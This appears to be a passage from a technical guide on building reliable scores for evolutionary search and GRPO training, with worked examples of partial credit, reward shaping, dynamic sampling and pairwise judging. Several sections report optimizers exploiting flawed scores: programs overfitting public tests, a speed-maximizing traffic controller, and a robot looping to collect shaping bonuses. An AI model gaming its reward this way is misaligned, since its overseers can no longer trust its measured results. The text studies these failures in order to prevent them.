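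#### Two evolutionary searches

*Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) adapted FunSearch to write recipes for a baking contest. A language model scored the recipes during the search, and four models later rated the winners' creativity from 1 to 5. The average selection score was 4.00 with a single round and 4.71 with repeated search, but creativity was about 4.1 in both cases. The selection score also covered taste, appearance, crowd appeal and an accompanying story, which makes this result less surprising.

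In a second experiment with 180 recipes, selecting with a 17-billion-parameter model gave creativity ratings 0.16 points lower (standard error 0.065) than selecting with an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model was also one of the four final judges, which would more likely have raised the ratings of its own selections than lowered them. So a larger judge doesn't necessarily give better scores. However, scorer size and temperature together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, and no people judged the generated recipes.

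Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, had a firmer trusted measure. Their dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 program searches by four systems, including searches on ten problems from programming contests. The searches saw only public test scores, and the researchers later ran the successive best programs on the contests' private tests. By their count of 30 cases, private performance improved in 9, fell below that of the starting program in 9, and didn't change in 12. (They write that two of the four systems got worse on at least 30 percent of their problems, but their counts imply three.)

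Some losses were only a few rating points, but others were large. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests even though its public score had risen, while the open-source system OpenEvolve gained 1,606. Both systems used the same public score, so a check done with one search method may not hold for another.

### Exploits that a pilot can't find

A pilot sample will usually miss rare exploits that strong optimization finds. If one output in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the score, a pilot of 50 has a 0.5 percent chance of including one. A search that scores 50,000 outputs will almost certainly find one, and selection will then produce more like it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a traffic example. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but a controller trained to maximize average speed did worse on commute times than typical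 human drivers.

A short trial goes further than a pilot, but it can also stop too early. In the medical runs, a trial of 100 steps would have ended well before the HealthBench score began to fall. The trusted measure therefore needs to stay in use during the full run. Mahmoud and colleagues applied theirs to 300 prompts every 25 steps, because they could not have known when to stop from the training reward alone.

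## Repairing a score that fails the checks

The repair depends on which check failed. A noisy score needs more measurements, shared test questions or two-stage evaluation. Plateaus, unbalanced terms, silent groups and scores that nobody can calibrate need other remedies. Sometimes changing the search is easier than changing the score.

### Partial credit for plateaus

Partial credit breaks ties by rewarding progress toward a goal that candidates haven't reached. In its 2026 guidance for AlphaEvolve, Google Cloud gives the example of programs that play matches in a tournament. If the score is the number of matches won, many programs tie, and the system can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt when it chooses parents. The suggested repair is

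$$\text{score} = \text{matches won} + w\cdot\frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{points possible}}, \qquad w < 1.$$

Suppose programs A and B have each won 3 of 10 matches, but A scored 40 percent of the possible points and B scored 60 percent. Let the score be the number of wins plus $w$ times the fraction of possible points. With $w = 0.5$, A gets 3.20 and B gets 3.30, so the search can rank B above A. Program C, which won 4 matches with 30 percent of the points, gets 4.15 and still ranks above both. With $w = 10$, B would get 9 and C only 7, so the search would rank B above C even though C won more matches.

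The limit on $w$ depends on the units. If the score uses the share of ten matches won, each match is worth 0.1, so $w$ has to be below 0.1.

Even a correctly weighted tie-breaker can mislead the search, because it decides which of the tied candidates the search builds on. If cautious programs score fewer points but are closer to winning, the search will move away from them. In GRPO, the tie-breaker can also have a large effect however small its weight $w$ is. When no answer in a group wins a match, only the points differ, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into full-size advantages.

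For programming tasks, Google Cloud recommends giving a program that passes four of five tests a score of 0.8. AlphaEvolve ignores programs that get no score, so with an all-or-nothing test it would ignore partly correct ones. Google Cloud also suggests penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to satisfying a constraint. On another page, however, it recommends treating correctness as a hard gate, so that a wrong program gets a failure score however fast it is. A team can follow both recommendations by giving partial credit for correctness alone and rewarding speed only when every test passes.

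Partial credit works for reasoning problems too if a checker can verify the intermediate answers. In SCOPE-RL, Liu and colleagues had a language model split each training problem into sub-questions beforehand. When fewer than half of the trained model's eight answers to a problem were right, it tried again with the sub-questions in the prompt. If it got the first $k$ of $m$ sub-questions right before its first mistake, its reward was

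$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{m} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{every sub-answer and the final answer are right}].$$

A model that gets only the third of four sub-questions wrong scores 0.25. The fourth answer earns no credit because the model may have guessed it.

This stage of training raised average accuracy on four benchmarks to 65.9 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for ordinary GRPO. Using sub-questions for every problem gave only 58.5 percent. Partial credit may not explain the whole gain, because the method needs a second set of answers for each hard problem and the sub-questions also show the model how to approach it.

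### Potential-based shaping

Bonuses for progress during an attempt can make a bad policy optimal. Suppose a robot starts three steps from a goal and gets 1 point for every step toward it, with no penalty for stepping back. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 percent. Walking straight to the goal earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ in bonuses, while stepping forward and back forever earns $1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + \dots = 5.26$. The robot therefore scores higher by never reaching the goal, unless reaching it is worth more than about 3.2 points.

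Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999 with potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state $s$ is, and adds a bonus for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, 0.9 here. When the bonuses are discounted and added up, each potential cancels against the next. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for an attempt of $T$ steps as

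$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $G$ is the original discounted return and $G'$ the return with bonuses. The starting state $s_0$ doesn't depend on the policy. If the attempt goes on forever and the potential is bounded, the term with $\gamma^T$ vanishes. Every policy then gains the same constant, so the best policy stays the best.

For the robot, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. Walking straight there earns bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which total 3.00 after discounting. If the robot first steps forward and back, it earns 1.2 and −0.7 before making the same three moves, and the discounted total is again 3.00. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that single steps in a loop can earn positive bonuses, but looping can't raise the total. It also restates the converse, that apart from rescaling the reward,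 no other bonus based on transitions preserves the best policy in every task.

If attempts can end, the potential has to be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Otherwise, a policy can gain extra reward by ending in a state with a high potential. The choice of potential also affects how fast the agent learns, and a poor one may not help at all. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an extension of the method that converts any bonus into potential-based form. Other researchers later showed that this extension can change which policy is best.

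The guarantee also limits how much shaping can help searches that compare only the total scores of complete attempts. If all attempts start in the same state and end with zero potential, shaping adds the same constant to each discounted total, so tied attempts stay tied. Shaping can help methods that learn from individual steps, but it can't repair a GRPO group whose attempts all score the same. Adding credit for how close the robot finished would break the tie, but that is ordinary partial credit and doesn't have the same guarantee.

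### Rescaling unbalanced terms

When one term dominates a weighted sum, Google Cloud advises dividing each term by its value for the starting program, so that every term starts at 1. This removes differences in units, but one term can still dominate if it varies more than the others. Suppose the starting program has a latency of 200 milliseconds and an error rate of 10 percent, and the pilot programs have spreads of 2 milliseconds and 5 percentage points. After the division, the spreads are 0.01 and 0.5, so with equal weights the error rate has 50 times as much effect on the score as latency.

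Dividing each term by its spread in the pilot sample is usually better. In the earlier example of correctness, speed and brevity, it would raise correctness's share of the score's variance from about 1 percent to 91 percent. But if most of a term's spread is noise, dividing by it magnifies the noise, so the term needs to be measured better first. The divisors should also stay fixed during a run, or the same program will get different scores at different times.

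AlphaEvolve can also handle several scores without combining them. It keeps the best program for each score and tracks the Pareto frontier, the programs that no other program beats on every score. Google Cloud recommends at most three to five scores, because with more, almost every program is on the frontier and the search lacks direction.

A different scaling problem arises when a language model reads the scores in its prompt. The model may treat $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-8}$ as nearly equal, although one is ten times the other. Converting the scores to a range such as 0 to 100 makes the difference obvious.

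### Getting signal from silent groups

#### Choosing tasks of middling difficulty

One remedy for silent groups is to train on prompts that the model solves about half the time. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt during training and kept only prompts whose success rate fell within a chosen range, such as 25 to 75 percent. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 4.2 percentage points. Plain GRPO reached 26.3 percent, and filtering once beforehand with a stronger model reached 28.4 percent. The larger gain on AIME, 10 points, amounts to only three questions.

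Their theoretical argument is less convincing. For a prompt with success rate $p$, they state that the KL divergence between the starting model and the best one is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This lower bound peaks at 50 percent, but it isn't valid in general. For $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, their exact formula gives 0.035, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.045. With a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the exact divergence is 20.2 at a success rate of 10 percent, 11.8 at 50 percent and 2.4 at 90 percent, so the model has the most left to learn from the hardest of these prompts. The better argument for prompts with middling success rates is that their rewards vary most and their groups rarely contain only successes or only failures.

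#### Dynamic sampling and its cost

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule called dynamic sampling. The system generates a group of answers to each prompt, discards groups whose answers all get the same score, and continues with new prompts until the batch is full. This was the last of five changes they added to GRPO, and it produced the largest gain, raising a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 percent. They report that training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer updates. Generating extra answers also adds little time if the batch can't finish until its longest answers are done.

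If a share $s$ of groups is silent, filling a batch takes $1/(1-s)$ times as many answers, or 1.8 times as many when 44 percent are silent. Kim and colleagues timed a version that always sampled three times as many prompts as it trained on. With a 14-billion-parameter model, each training step took 1.83 times as long as with GRPO. Their own method, which tests each prompt with a quarter of the answers before generating the rest, took 1.21 times as long as GRPO. The table shows how many answers, in millions, each method needed to reach a common accuracy target.

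| Model size | Answers per prompt | GRPO | Dynamic sampling | Testing prompts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 15.97 | 42.02 | 10.57 |
| 4 billion | 64 | 2.50 | never | 1.66 |
| 8 billion | 64 | 1.56 | 2.70 | 1.04 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 4.10 | 4.92 | 2.15 |

By this measure, dynamic sampling was worse than doing nothing about silent groups. Always tripling the number of prompts is wasteful when few groups are silent, so a system that stops sampling once its batch is full would probably do better. Testing prompts first helped less with small groups, and at 16 answers per prompt it saved almost nothing for the smallest and largest models.

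Having fewer silent groups doesn't guarantee a better final model. *Prompt replay* (2026) reused prompts that had recently given a strong signal. This greatly reduced silent groups and raised accuracy faster at first, but ordinary training eventually caught up.

#### Larger groups for hard prompts

In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) object that filtering can keep discarding the hard prompts from which a model has most to learn. They tested a small mathematics model that solved 26.5 percent of problems with one attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 81.3 percent at least once, so more attempts can produce right answers to most of the problems it fails on a single attempt. Their method gives hard prompts more attempts, for example by sampling until a set number of answers are right. They report that training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same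 total number of answers.

*BroRL* (2025) argues for sampling much larger groups of answers on every prompt. Its analysis finds that answers missing from the sample can cause an update to lower the total probability of correct answers, and that this effect shrinks as groups grow. In its simulations, large enough groups eliminated these drops. But the compute needed rises in proportion to group size, and Bay and Yearick's estimates show diminishing returns.

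Errors in the checker also matter more when you search harder for rare successes. Suppose a model solves a prompt 0.5 percent of the time, and the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of its wrong answers. About two thirds of the accepted answers are then wrong, so sampling until enough answers pass will mostly collect mistakes. Someone should read a few of the accepted answers before using more compute on such prompts.

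#### Learning from unanimous groups

Some methods try to learn from silent groups instead of avoiding them. RL-ZVP bases the size of its updates on how uncertain the model was about each token, and LENS penalizes wrong answers more when the model was confident. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added both to a version of GRPO that reuses prompts and found that results hardly changed. For RL-ZVP, the gains were 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points across six averages. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but small gains are plausible, since a model's confidence is a weak guide to which of several wrong answers is closest to correct.

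Two other methods in the comparison, which trained on a stronger model's answers, improved results on image tasks but lowered them on text and video tasks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model without any such addition on 190 problems that the model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The reward gave no signal, and the updates came mainly from the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

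#### When no attempt succeeds

Resampling can't help if the model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* using star-shaped graphs. The model had to find the path from the center to a given endpoint, and it never succeeded on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each.

Three methods intended for sparse rewards all failed. Two of them score an intermediate step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed, but all of those attempts failed, so every step scored zero. Using stronger models to continue the attempts produced nonzero scores for 50 to 60 percent of steps, but the trained model still didn't learn and often ended up repeating characters.

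Adding an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes worked without changing the algorithm. Other easy graphs didn't help. On graphs with two branches, the model learned to explore only two, and on graphs whose branches had two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. The easier tasks therefore have to require the same skill as the hard one, and it is difficult to know beforehand whether they do outside such a controlled example.

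### Comparing candidates in pairs

Sometimes no formula for quality exists, but people or models can say which of two candidates is better. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, built an evolutionary search on such comparisons, using one language model both to write the answers and to judge them:

1. The model writes an initial pool of answers to a problem.
2. It compares pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The system discards the result if the preference changes with the order.
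3. A statistical model converts the results into a quality estimate for each answer, with a margin of uncertainty.
4. The system concentrates further comparisons on answers that could still be the best, and shows some strong answers and their estimates to the language model, which writes new ones.

The statistical model, known as Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a quality $\theta$ and assumes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

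Two equally good answers each win half the time, and an answer that is 1 unit better wins 73 percent of the time. The estimates combine many comparisons, so an answer's rank doesn't depend on a single one.

On 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, the search reached 94 percent accuracy, at least 20 percentage points above any other method tested. On 99 programming problems, it reached 37.4 percent, more than 12 points above two other iterative methods. One of those, GEPA, improves a prompt instead of an individual answer, so its result isn't fully comparable. Choosing among independent answers with the same kind of comparison was also competitive on the programming problems, which suggests that good selection explains much of the gain.

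Comparing each pair of answers in both orders removes a preference for whichever comes first, but not a preference for confident answers. Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method will amplify such biases. The estimates are also relative, so the best answer in a bad pool can look excellent. Including a reference candidate and a null candidate in the pool makes this visible.

Google Cloud suggests having an expert choose the better candidate in each of many pairs, then fitting a logistic regression to those choices and using the resulting formula as a fixed score. It advises against using a language model's rubric ratings directly, because they are slow, noisy and easy to exploit. A fitted formula is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can still be wrong about candidates unlike those the expert saw. Duel-Evolve instead keeps comparing new candidates as they appear. A team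 using a fixed formula should also ask the expert to compare some of the search's later candidates.

### Changing the search instead

A better starting point can put a search in a region where scores already differ. For language models, supervised training on as little as 1 percent of the labeled prompts can be enough to do this. But a more advanced starting point doesn't always lead to better results. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the circle-packing problem from two starting programs. One placed tiny circles in fixed positions, and all three runs from it reached the same good result. The other arranged the circles in rings and calculated the largest possible radii, but two of its three runs ended with worse packings. Adding a prompt that described good and bad solutions fixed this. Because these results come from so few runs, a short trial from each starting point is a safer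 guide than how advanced the program looks.

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced, is an option when the score leads the wrong way. It ignores the score and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. A common measure is the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviors found so far,

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}\left(b(x),b_i\right),$$

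where $b(x)$ describes the behavior of candidate $x$. For a robot in a maze, $b(x)$ might be the place where it stops. Rewarding closeness to the exit can trap the robot in a dead end near it, while rewarding new stopping places leads it to explore the other corridors.

On the ten-bit trap, describing each string by its number of ones gives only 11 possible behaviors. A search that rewards new behaviors will soon try the string of all ones, which the score discourages. Describing each string by all its bits would give 1,024 behaviors. Novelty search therefore depends on a good description of behavior, just as ordinary search depends on a good score. In a large space, it can use its whole budget on candidates that are new but useless.

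#### A new formulation

If several search methods stop at the same score, the formulation of the problem may be limiting them. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty inequality, for example, all three methods they tested improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482. That gain is about 20 times AlphaEvolve's, which had lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 under the old formulation.

The result is for one problem, and experts had to find the new formulation. A smaller change also helped with circle packing. The researchers added a function to the prompt that calculates the largest radii for given centers, so the programs only had to find good positions for the circles. Independent sampling then matched ShinkaEvolve's result, although it needed 1,000 programs.

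A new formulation can accidentally describe an easier problem or admit invalid solutions. You can catch some of these mistakes by converting a known solution to the new form and checking that it gets the expected score, but the winning solution still needs a check against the original problem.

### Repeating the checks

A repair can cause a new failure, so the team needs to repeat every check afterward, including those the old score passed. Partial credit may raise the score of a null candidate. For example, if two of five tests expect an empty output, a program that does nothing now scores 0.4 instead of 0. A new term may also add noise or reward the wrong quality. Repeating the checks takes less work if the team has saved the pilot candidates, because it can rescore them. If the search's moves or starting point have changed, the team needs to sample new candidates.

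Signal also fades during a run. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) logged an ordinary GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of eight. The share of silent groups rose from 53.6 percent early in training to 61.8 percent late in training. In *DAPO*, the share of prompts that the model always solved kept growing, and Kim and colleagues saw reward variance fall steadily under GRPO.

Removing solved prompts slows this loss, but the removal shouldn't be permanent. Kim and colleagues found that 18.8 percent of the prompts a model fully solved in one pass through the data were not fully solved in the next. Retesting a sample of the removed prompts now and then would show whether any should return.

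A team can pause an evolutionary search every few generations to run the same checks. If the team then changes the score, it has to rescore every stored candidate before resuming the search. Otherwise an old candidate may survive only because it got its score under easier rules.

### When not to optimize

Sometimes no affordable repair works. Google Cloud states that AlphaEvolve can't search on a problem if a person has to judge every candidate, and that the team should first build an automatic measure or a simulation. Even with a new measure, a search is a poor investment if the measure disagrees with experts about the best candidates, or if making it reliable enough would cost more than the improvement is worth.

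The team can still generate 20 varied candidates and have an expert choose one. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take five hours. This approach gives up gains that a long search might have found, but it optimizes much less against a flawed score. The expert's choices and reasons can later help the team build a better score.
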